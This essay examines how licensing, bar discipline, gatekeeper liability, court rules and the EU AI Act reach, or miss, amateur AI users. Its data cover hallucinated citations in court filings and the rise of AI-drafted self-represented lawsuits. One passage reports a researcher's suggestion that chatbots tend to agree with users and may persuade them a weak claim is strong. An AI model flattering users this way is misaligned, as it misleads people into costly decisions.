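# AI safety rules for professionals, and the amateur users they do not bind

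## What are professional safeguards, and whom do they miss?

A professional safeguard is a rule that limits harm by binding a trained or licensed person, who faces discipline for breaking it. Law and medicine depend heavily on such rules, which change little when professionals use artificial intelligence (AI). A lawyer is still responsible for a brief that software drafted, and a doctor is still responsible for a treatment that a program suggested. But people without a licence can use the same AI systems. A layperson, or amateur, is someone who uses AI for a task that trained people normally do, without having their training, licence or duties.

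Suppose a lawyer and a self-represented litigant (a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer, "pro se" in American usage) each file a brief citing a case that a chatbot invented. Both answer to the judge, who can strike the brief, impose a fine or, if the problem is serious enough, dismiss the claim. The lawyer also answers to a client, who may sue, and to a licensing body, which can end the lawyer's career by revoking their licence. The litigant can lose the case and some money, but has no client or professional licence.

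An invented citation is usually *careless use*, in which the user does not check the output and someone else is harmed, here the opponent and the court staff who search for the case. Misuse of AI takes two other forms. In *use that harms the user*, the person who trusts the output is also the victim, as when someone follows bad advice about a dose. In *deliberate attack*, the user wants the AI's help to do harm. These forms can overlap (the litigant with the invented case may wreck a good claim of his own), but the distinction matters because different controls work on each. A warning on the screen might stop someone from taking the wrong dose, but it will not stop someone planning a burglary.

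### How the safeguard works

Safeguards for lawyers start with entry to the profession, which takes years of study, an examination and, in the United States, an inquiry into the applicant's character. Once licensed, lawyers have a duty to check their work. A lawyer who cites a case should have read it, and blaming a junior associate for an error is no better an excuse than blaming a chatbot. A named individual signs the work and is personally responsible for it, so it is clear afterwards who is to blame. The licensing body can reprimand, suspend or disbar lawyers, and because losing a licence can mean losing a working lifetime of income, the threat deters people whom a modest fine would not. If a mistake costs the client money, the lawyer's liability insurance may pay, though not every jurisdiction requires lawyers to carry it. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask how a firm works before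 setting its premium.

Medicine runs on much the same sequence, with a medical board in place of the bar.

These steps depend on one another. A duty to check is most useful when the person under it knows how to check, and a lawyer knows where to look up a case and roughly what a real one looks like. A court can put the same duty on a self-represented litigant, but it will be less effective. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) surveys the economics of making one party pay for another's wrongs, and much of its analysis begins from people who cannot pay. The threat of damages alone gives someone with few assets too little reason to take care, because he cannot pay them. Licences and insurance both address this problem. A lawyer with no money still has a licence to protect, and an insured one can compensate the client, but the typical amateur has neither a licence nor insurance.

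Computer security has no general licence. Nobody has to pass an examination before looking for flaws in software, and no board can strike off a bad security researcher. Employers are the main substitute. As Kraakman explains, a firm that must pay for its employees' wrongs has reason to screen, train, monitor and discipline them, and it can often monitor them better than a court could. Contracts also set limits. A company that wants its systems tested agrees with the tester which machines are covered, and a tester who goes beyond the agreement loses its protection. More recently, AI vendors have begun to vet security researchers before giving them access to stronger models.

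One weakness of these substitutes, compared with a licence, is that they end when the relationship ends. A dismissed employee can carry on at home with the same skills. They can also fail while the relationship lasts. Kraakman reports an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm automatically liable for its staff's crimes may choose not to look for them, because finding them makes its own punishment more likely.

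### Gatekeepers, and going round them

Professionals may do wrong themselves, but they can also make it harder for other people to do wrong. A lawyer can refuse to file a claim the client has made up, and a pharmacist can refuse to fill a forged prescription.

The standard theory of this role comes from Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, an article on when the law should punish people who could have prevented a wrong they did not commit. His examples range from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire people without the right to work. One form of this liability, which he named "gatekeeper liability", falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. The law still pursues the wrongdoer, but it also recruits the wrongdoer's associates and business contacts as "de facto cops on the beat".

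He set four conditions for success. First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to step in, because otherwise the law adds nothing. Third, they must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make them detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

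The reliability condition matters most for AI. A safeguard is no use if people can easily avoid it. Auditors are a good example of a safeguard that is hard to avoid. The law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to have its accounts audited, and because every auditor faces similar liability, a company that one auditor turns away gains little by trying the next. If companies could legally skip the audit, or if one audit firm in ten would approve any accounts, honest auditors would lose business without stopping the companies they turned away.

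How much AI strains this condition depends on what the gatekeeper was withholding. Some gatekeepers withhold a legal act that only they may perform, such as signing a prescription or an audit report. AI leaves their control largely unchanged, since a chatbot can recommend a prescription drug but a law-abiding pharmacy will still require a doctor's signature. Other gatekeepers withhold know-how, which AI can supply to anyone. Courts are a mixed case. The law generally lets people represent themselves, but most didn't file twenty-page briefs full of citations because they couldn't write them. Computer security has hardly any legal act to withhold, because attack code runs the same whoever wrote it, so lack of skill was almost the only barrier.

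The company that runs an AI model can also act as a gatekeeper. Users can reach a *hosted model* only through a company's service, where the company can filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) traces how regulators curbed the worst harms on the internet while regulating lightly. They could do so because firms that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material had business models and technical designs that let regulators conscript them to block material or identify wrongdoers. Companies that host AI models are in a similar position, although a user they refuse can reword the request or try a laxer company. Gatekeeping fails with an *open-weight model*, because its trained parameters, the "weights", are available for download and anyone with adequate hardware can run it without the maker's involvement.

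Even without downloads, gatekeeper liability is hard to justify. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it is justified only if adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many complicated conditions that are hard to establish. The argument concerns corporate wrongdoing, where there is usually a firm with assets to sue. Suing an amateur with no money deters little, which strengthens the case for holding a gatekeeper liable, but an amateur can also get around a hosted service more easily than a listed company can do without an auditor, which weakens it.

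### Does training make people careful?

A profession controls more than access. In July 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI separates ability from skill. For most of history, people needed skill to do something, but computers began to change that. Schneier's example of the earlier situation is L0pht, a group of seven hackers who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in thirty minutes. He calls the claim partly real and partly bravado, but whatever they could do depended on their skill. Later, "script kiddies" ran attack tools that others had written, with little understanding of how the tools worked. AI widens the gap much further, since many current systems can conduct an attack with little direction.

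In Schneier's argument, the professional safeguard is character. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier's explanation is that the long process of acquiring the skill "also instills a moral and ethical code". People with ability but no skill, he writes, are often outsiders who belong to no professional community and follow none of its norms. People who get the ability from an AI system can skip the years of training that would have instilled the code.

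Another possible explanation is that training selects people who were already careful more than it makes people careful. Two readers raised versions of this in the comments under Schneier's essay. One, writing as Winter, noted that a would-be poisoner who chooses medical school must hide dangerous impulses for over a decade, under supervisors who tend to fail students they find alarming. That is a slow and uncertain route for someone with poor impulse control. Clive Robinson thought the sorting starts earlier, because people who want to be doctors or engineers mostly want to heal and build, while people who want to do harm look for something quicker. Neither filter is perfect. Winter mentions Harold Shipman, the British family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering fifteen of his patients.

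Neither side offers data, and the rarity of murderous doctors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because murderers are rare in every group. To show that training makes doctors less likely to murder, one would want to compare their murder rate with that of similar people who never trained. Ideally, the comparison would be between applicants who barely got into medical school and those who barely missed. Even then, any difference might arise because doctors have more to lose.

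For deliberate attack the dispute makes less difference than one might expect. If training instils norms, AI gives dangerous ability to people who never acquired the norms. If training filters people, AI gives it to people whom the filter would have stopped. Either way the protection goes. (How much ability AI really adds is a separate question. Robinson notes that libraries have long held information about poisons, and that most people cannot get "from page to poisoning".)

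The difference between training and selection matters more for carelessness. If lawyers check their citations because someone taught them to, then instruction and well-placed warnings might help amateurs develop a similar habit. If they check because law schools and bar examiners let through mainly people who are already careful, a warning will do much less, and the safeguard has to be in the product. Both explanations are probably partly true. Lawyers almost certainly have to learn how to verify a case citation, but an ethics course is very unlikely to have stopped Shipman.

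### A law that leaves private users out

Some AI rules explicitly exclude non-professional users. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides most of its duties between "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except where the use is "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts individuals using AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' obligations. The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, with effect from 27 July according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both provisions unchanged.

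Whether a user counts as a deployer depends on the kind of activity, not the kind of AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat an activity as professional if it brings a regular economic benefit or belongs to a business, trade, occupation or freelance practice. A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into an AI system at work is therefore a deployer, but a patient who enters the same symptoms into the same system at home is not.

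The exclusion extends beyond the home. Since August 2026, deployers have had to label deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for real. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list three examples of private use to which deployer duties do not apply: making deepfakes of one's own household, a student's AI-written homework, and deepfakes that an individual makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media. The last example is surprising because a post can reach millions of people. According to Conventus Law, a legal publication, an earlier draft would have denied the exclusion to someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The section on personal use in the final guidelines contains no such limit.

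Three things narrow the gap. First, the provider has its own duties whoever the user is. In the European Commission's example, a family that makes a Christmas card with deepfakes need not label it, but the company behind the image generator must still put a machine-readable mark in the picture. Second, other law, such as data protection law, still applies. Third, the Commission says crime never counts as purely personal, even when the criminal makes no money from it, though this reading does not bind the courts.

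The crime exception matters for the newest part of the Act, the 2026 amendments, which ban AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Under the recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers may not use any system for that purpose. Whether the ban covers a private person who makes an intimate image of a neighbour therefore seems to depend on whether criminal law already forbids making it. The rules for providers are clearer. A company may not market a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes them, and it must account for foreseeable misuse when judging its safeguards. If someone gets round them,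 what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the company released the system, and may differ for open-source releases, according to the recital.

Openly released models create a further gap in the labelling rules. The Act exempts many AI systems under free and open-source licences, but not from the transparency duties, so a finished open-source image generator must still mark its output. However, the European Commission treats an open-source model that is not yet a complete system as outside those duties, and only encourages its maker to build in marking. When someone downloads such a model and makes deepfakes for fun, the maker may therefore have no duty to mark the output, and the user may have no duty to label it.

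### Measuring the gap

*Coverage* is the share of known cases in which the person responsible is subject to a given rule. In a hypothetical set of 100 briefs with invented citations, 60 of them written by people without lawyers, bar discipline would have a coverage of 40 percent, and the judge's power to punish bad filings would have a coverage of 100 percent. Whether amateurs are regulated therefore depends on which rule is meant.

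A rule with high coverage may still not work. A judge may have power over every litigant but deter few of them if most have never heard of the penalty. Amateurs can also be reached even where a rule's coverage is low. The EU's labelling duty covers almost none of the deepfakes that private people make for themselves, but the provider's duty to mark the image applies wherever the image ends up.

The word "known" needs the most caution. When a court filing contains a false citation, the opposing side has every reason to look it up, and the judge may describe it in a public ruling. A person who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot at home may leave no record, and a competent hacker tries not to leave one. The same coverage figure would therefore mean different things in law, medicine and computer security, and it is easiest to trust where somebody is paid to find the mistakes.

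## How much AI misuse in court comes from people without lawyers?

People without lawyers account for about 59 percent of the US entries in the best-known public list of AI misuse in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who does research at the business school HEC Paris, compiles the list. He started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on "hallucinations", the false material that AI systems invent (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags court decisions. By 23 November 2026 he had 2,334 cases from the United States and dozens of other countries.

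### What gets into the database

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal, not a filing. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses a party's use of AI more than in passing and the court finds, or implies, that the party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

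The typical entry involves a fabricated case. Others involve false quotations, misdescribed real cases, or laws that no longer exist. The court may impose a fine, give a warning or do nothing. In one federal case in Indiana, a self-represented plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more fabrications. A few entries concern people other than lawyers and litigants. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained false quotations, and a German court cut an expert's fee to zero.

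A fabrication enters the database only if someone notices it and a court connects it with AI and writes about it. Cases drop out at each step, for example when a judge dismisses a weak claim without checking its citations or the parties settle first. Courts can also connect an error with AI when a person made it. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri insurance case, the court eventually accepted a technical audit suggesting that the lawyers' errors had a human source, as Charlotin notes in the entry.

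Courts usually infer AI use from the error itself. Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted its entries. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 listed the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". The database also has no column for intent. Most entries probably reflect careless use, but a litigant who knowingly cited a fake case would look the same.

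### Lawyers and amateurs in the count

Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted in the October download, 885 involved self-represented litigants, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved others, such as experts and judges. Bar discipline binds only lawyers, so it covers about 39 percent of these entries. The pattern seems similar outside the United States, since *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the database's entries worldwide involve people representing themselves.

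The database marks 116 of its 587 US lawyer entries as having led to a professional sanction, which is one in five of the lawyer entries and 8 percent of all US entries. The true figure may be higher, because bar proceedings can continue after the case that prompted them ends.

The split between self-represented litigants and legal professionals has hardly changed in a year. In October 2025, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn found 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Self-represented litigants made up 58 percent of the combined total then and 60 percent a year later, when the total was more than five times as large.

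Pfefferkorn mainly wanted to know which lawyers were getting caught. She read the court orders in the 114 cases and looked up the lawyers' firms, finding 129. Half were solo practices and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. This doesn't show that small firms are more likely than large ones to file fake citations, because small firms also do much of the country's litigation. But it would make sense if they were, since a lawyer practising alone has no colleague to check the brief, and Pfefferkorn describes small practices as short of time and support staff.

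She suggested that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's fallibility and have taught their staff about it, and that every state bar could require training on AI research tools. But she pointed out that no number of courses or ethics opinions would fix the problem among self-represented litigants, who are the larger group, because they don't take the courses and the opinions aren't addressed to them. In her view, many of them rely on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer, and those tools have served them poorly.

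Discipline has not stopped lawyers either. Vaquill counted 4 US lawyer entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October. Because the 2026 figure covers little more than nine months, the daily rate had more than doubled since 2025. Lawyers had had plenty of warning by then. A New York judge fined two of them in 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented, which made news around the world, and the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024.

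Discipline may still have reduced the number of fake citations. Lawyers' use of AI was growing over the same period, and nobody knows how many fake citations they would have filed if their licences had not been at risk. But the figures show that binding a professional is not enough by itself.

More recently the total has begun to fall. Robert gives worldwide counts of 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of the fall may only reflect delays in counting, because a ruling often comes months after the filing it discusses and Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, so the latest quarters are likely to grow. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the fall, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, this matters a good deal for people without lawyers, because a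 more accurate chatbot helps everyone who uses it, licensed or not.

Charlotin also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and the courts' caseload supports him. The database has 1,492 US entries from more than three years of federal and state litigation, while federal district courts alone receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

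### More people are suing without a lawyer

The database counts known errors. Two studies from 2026 looked instead at who files lawsuits and how many of the documents appear to be AI-written. Drafting a complaint with a chatbot is not misuse, and someone with a good claim and no money for a lawyer may be using both the chatbot and the court properly. But the studies show how quickly the number of filers who are not subject to bar discipline is growing.

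Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards. They left out prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and organised mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of the remaining cases had a self-represented party. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers held roughly steady.

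Several details of the rise are consistent with AI having caused it. Nearly all of it came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. It was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and similar cases, where writing a clear account of the facts is much of the early work, and hardly affected specialised fields such as patents. It was also nationwide. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

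Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on a random sample of 1,600 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from 2019 to 2026. The detector raised one false alarm in the 800 checks on complaints from before the AI period. It flagged 1 percent of complaints from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

The extra cases add to the courts' workload. Self-represented cases take as long as before, but more happens in each. By the second quarter of 2025, the average one generated 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and the like) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose 158 percent.

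Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same main figure in about 2.8 million federal filings between fiscal years 2008 and 2025. This study counted only plaintiffs without lawyers. The self-represented share averaged 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94 percent after it. The share's annual growth increased from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about three points, with no clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people took up the tool gradually. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 the share was 22.3 percent.

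For the second half of the study, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, all from the two broad categories where the rise was largest. Cohen-Sasson scored each one without a commercial detector, using three features that research has linked to AI prose: sentences of even length, words that AI systems overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson set a threshold and subtracted the share of older complaints above it. The net share above the threshold was 13.9 percent for freely written complaints and 4.3 percent for those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for AI prose to show.

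The flagged complaints looked more professional and did worse. The table compares freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

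Only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, so the difference in wins could easily be due to chance. The difference in dismissals probably isn't, though the outcome figures leave out pending cases.

Complaints with more law in them may fail more often because AI makes them worse. Federal courts require facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at producing legal prose than at drawing out what happened to the plaintiff. AI may also have changed which cases people file. If drafting takes almost no effort, more people will file weak claims that would have failed anyway. Cohen-Sasson adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a poor case is a good one.

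Under that last mechanism, using AI would harm the plaintiff, who may lose a $405 filing fee and months of effort on a claim that a candid adviser would have talked them out of. But the study cannot separate these explanations, and Cohen-Sasson notes that some people value being heard by a court even if they lose. People without lawyers also usually lose, with or without AI. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy calls it "very, very, very rare" for one of them to win.

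Cohen-Sasson's net figure was 9.8 percent for freely written complaints and forms combined. If AI drafted the complaints in one in ten of the 41,490 self-represented federal cases filed in fiscal 2025, that would be over 4,000 complaints in one year, compared with 885 self-represented entries in the database from all US courts since 2023. Most AI-assisted filings by amateurs therefore never lead to an entry. Many contain no fabricated citation, especially since a complaint may need few citations or none, but some must contain one that nobody caught.

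### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Both studies compare the years before ChatGPT with the years after it, so any effect of AI is mixed in with the effects of everything else that changed after 2022. It would be better to compare people who had access to chatbots with similar people who didn't, but ChatGPT became available to the whole country at once. Shah and Levy call their paper "necessarily descriptive" for this reason, and say only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI playing a role.

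Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that even this goes too far. It offers two rival explanations. Household debt has climbed since 2021, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot pay for a lawyer. The federal government also cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases. The article adds that self-represented filings rose 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, so they were less stable before chatbots than Shah and Levy suggest.

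The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People sued by creditors are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still push some people to sue, or keep them from hiring a lawyer when they do. The enforcement explanation fits better, since it concerns plaintiffs and the largest jump came in fiscal 2025. But self-represented filings were already well above their old level in fiscal 2024, before the change of government, so enforcement could explain part of the 2025 jump but not the start of the rise.

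Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that shifts in the courts' workload also explain some of the rise in self-represented filings. The ratio of self-represented filings to other filings rose by about 60 percent after ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for court district and case type reduced that rise to 36 percent. AI probably explains a large part of what remains, but neither study can show how large.

Legal writing is hard for AI detectors to classify. They look for habits typical of AI writing, but lawyers and courts use a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which leaves a detector fewer signals to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same set of California complaints, depending on its settings.

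To get a steadier estimate, the Stanford team needed legal documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They took filings from Charlotin's database, reasoning that fabricated cases revealed AI use, and combined them with comparison documents. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled the filings with fabrications more than filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, the share rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco. The figures for both counties exclude debt collection cases.

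The 18 percent that Shah and Levy found is more likely to be too low than too high. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark they cite for Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors in general tend to falsely accuse people who write English as a second language. But Shah and Levy's own check was on legal text, and one false alarm in 800 is a good result. That check did not measure how much AI writing the detector missed. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70 percent to under 5 percent, and the Stanford team found that Pangram needed extensive tuning to work on court documents.

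### Are amateurs more careless?

Whether people without lawyers are more likely to file a fabricated citation is a separate question from whether the rules cover them. Answering it requires comparing each group's cases in the database with how much that group files. Lawyers handle most federal litigation, so we would expect them to account for most of the cases if both groups were equally careful.

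The database has 885 self-represented entries and 587 lawyer entries, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Among the federal cases that Shah and Levy counted for fiscal 2025, the ratio was 16.8 to 83.2, or about 0.2 to 1. The first ratio is about 7.5 times the second. If the two sources covered the same courts, and if courts caught and reported everyone equally, a self-represented case would be about 7.5 times as likely as a lawyer's to appear in the database.

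Neither condition holds. The database includes state courts, which hear over 90 percent of US civil cases and where people go without a lawyer much more often. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer. Even for federal courts, 16.8 percent is somewhat low because it leaves out prisoners, whom Charlotin's criteria do not exclude. ABA Journal puts the self-represented share of all federal civil suits and appeals at about a third. The answer depends heavily on which of these shares one uses.

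| Self-represented share | Basis | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | Federal civil cases without prisoners, fiscal 2025 | 7.5 |
| 22.3% | Federal plaintiffs without prisoners, last quarter of fiscal 2025 | 5.3 |
| 33% | All federal civil suits and appeals | 3.0 |
| 60% | Hypothetical break-even point | 1.0 |
| 75% | Litigants, as described at the Stanford conference | 0.5 |

Using the last figure reverses the conclusion and makes lawyers look twice as likely as amateurs to appear in the database. That row is almost certainly too extreme. Many unrepresented people in state courts are defendants in debt or eviction cases who file little or nothing, so they have few chances to cite a fake case. The database also leans towards federal courts. In one run of 34 US entries from early November 2025, at least 27 came from federal courts, and 18 of those involved self-represented litigants.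 The sample is too small to settle the question, but it suggests that the federal rows are more accurate than the bottom one. About 3 is a more defensible guess than 7.5.

Even that figure is probably inflated, because fabrications by people without lawyers are more likely to be caught. A self-represented litigant usually faces a lawyer, who has access to a case law database and a client who is paying to win. A lawyer who sues an unrepresented person has no opposing lawyer to check the citations. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a federal case in Connecticut, the judge fined a lawyer $500 for three fabricated cases. Charlotin quotes the judge as saying that the opponent, having no lawyer, was not in a position to alert the court, which had to spend its own time investigating. Other courts will have missed similar fabrications, which makes the lawyers' share look smaller than it is.

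Differences in reporting could instead make the share of misuse from people without lawyers look too small. Many state trial courts publish few written decisions, so fabrications are hardest to find in the courts where people most often appear without a lawyer. Some judges may also say nothing about an amateur's bad citation when they would have questioned a lawyer about it. Nobody has measured any of these effects. A fair estimate would require checking the citations in a random sample of filings from both groups, whether or not a judge had complained about them.

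## Which court rules bind people who represent themselves?

Most rules about what goes into a court filing apply to whoever signs it, licensed or not. Lawyers have further duties, which their bar enforces. In 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer who had found a problem in his AI-assisted filing, did not tell the judge and falsely blamed an intern, according to Vaquill. Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI use, and the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Judges can also order lawyers to take training. In April 2026 a Louisiana bankruptcy court fined a lawyer $2,750 and barred them until they completed a course on AI, according to Charlotin.

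Self-represented litigants answer only to the judge, who can fine them, make them pay the other side's costs, dismiss the case or restrict their future filings.

### Rule 11 without a lawyer

The main rule in federal trial courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every paper filed in a civil case. Signers certify, among other things, that to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", their legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Someone who copied a case from a chatbot without looking it up has made hardly any inquiry, so an honest belief that the case was real is a weak defence.

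An opponent who finds a fake case can ask the court for sanctions, but must first send the request to the litigant and wait 21 days. If the litigant withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the opponent cannot submit the request. A judge can also act alone, by ordering the litigant to explain the citation. The judge can then impose a fine payable to the court, but cannot use Rule 11 to award the opponent's legal fees. Either way, the penalty must be no heavier than needed to deter this litigant and others in a similar position.

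In one respect the rule is stricter for people without lawyers than for people with them. A judge may not fine a represented client for an argument with no basis in law, because getting the law right is the lawyer's job. People who represent themselves have taken on that job, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

In practice judges are often gentler with amateurs, as the rule's drafters expected. The 1983 committee notes set the same standard for everybody, but they let judges consider the circumstances of people without lawyers and take their lack of legal advice into account when choosing a penalty. Judges also have practical reasons to be lenient, since many of these litigants have little money and a large fine could scare off other people with good claims. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes the case of Oscar Brownfield, a substitute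 teacher and wrestling coach who sued an Oklahoma school district and filed a motion citing fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000 for its time responding, and the judge fined him $500. Court filings indicate that Brownfield had by then completed an $1,800 certificate course on hallucinations and ethical AI.

Federal courts also have an "inherent power" to punish misconduct, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). It can support large fee awards and even dismissal, but the judge generally has to find bad faith, and an amateur who trusted a chatbot has usually just been careless. (In a 2025 Colorado case that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe, a plaintiff quoted *Chambers* on this very power, in words that are not in the decision.)

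Courts can require people who keep filing baseless papers to get permission before each new filing. Federal appeals courts expect a judge to give the litigant notice first, document the frivolous or harassing filings, and make the order no broader than the abuse warrants. For an amateur, such an order is the closest equivalent to losing a professional licence, and unlike a fine, it works on someone with no money. But only a pattern of abuse justifies one, so courts can't use it to deal with a first fake citation.

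State courts have similar powers under their own rules. In March 2026 a California appeals court held in *Sheerer v. Panas* that the state's case law against AI-invented authorities applies equally to people without lawyers, according to California Attorney's Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*.

### A warning and a $66,000 bill

Alim Al-Hamim sued the landlords of his Colorado apartment without a lawyer, lost, and appealed. His brief cited eight cases that did not exist. The appeals court could not find them and ordered him to provide copies or explain why it should not punish him. He admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the brief.

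In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC*, Judge Lipinsky (2024) held that a litigant without a lawyer must follow the same procedural rules as a lawyer, even if he didn't know that AI can invent cases. The risk was publicly known by then, as newspapers had covered the first big fake-citation case more than a year before Al-Hamim filed. The court imposed no penalty because no Colorado appeals court had ruled on the question before, Al-Hamim had apologised, and the record showed no earlier fake citations. The landlords' law firm had neither pointed out the fake cases nor asked for its fees, which suggests that courts can't always rely on opposing lawyers to report fake citations.

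Al-Hamim still lost the appeal, and the court would not let him file a corrected brief. But a federal judge in the same state fined two lawyers $3,000 each over AI errors and called that the "least severe sanction adequate to deter and punish", according to Colorado Lawyer, a bar magazine.

The largest penalty against a self-represented litigant in Charlotin's database, as of March 2026, came from a federal court in California. Strom (2026) describes the case in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. A Chinese plaintiff sued ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, and the registry company Verisign, claiming that they had wrongly denied him the rights to addresses such as "a.com" and "1.com". He filed duplicate motions and routinely cited fake cases, even after apologising for earlier AI errors. He also said he was training five more people to use AI to sue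 the same law firm's clients. In December 2025 the judge said the litigation was in "bad faith" and awarded the defendants more than $66,000 in legal fees, after their lawyers had asked for more than $210,000.

The plaintiff knew about the problem and carried on, so this was no longer simple carelessness. After the award, he appealed with a 456-page brief made up mostly of motions he had already filed, including at least two that the judge had faulted for fake cases. After he threatened more lawsuits, at least two other people also sued Verisign. If he recruited them, an order restricting only his own filings would not have been enough.

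Fake citations usually lead to serious penalties only when something else is wrong too. Charlotin told Strom that they are often one factor among many, and that many of the litigants courts punish are also vexatious. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, the Missouri case that Lipinsky contrasted with Al-Hamim's, the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's appeal over fake citations, but the brief also broke several basic rules about what an appeal must contain. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the litigant also had to pay $10,000. Ignoring a warning also makes serious penalties more likely. A Michigan federal judge told Paul Kimmel in August 2025 to verify his citations and fined him in December after more misleading filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

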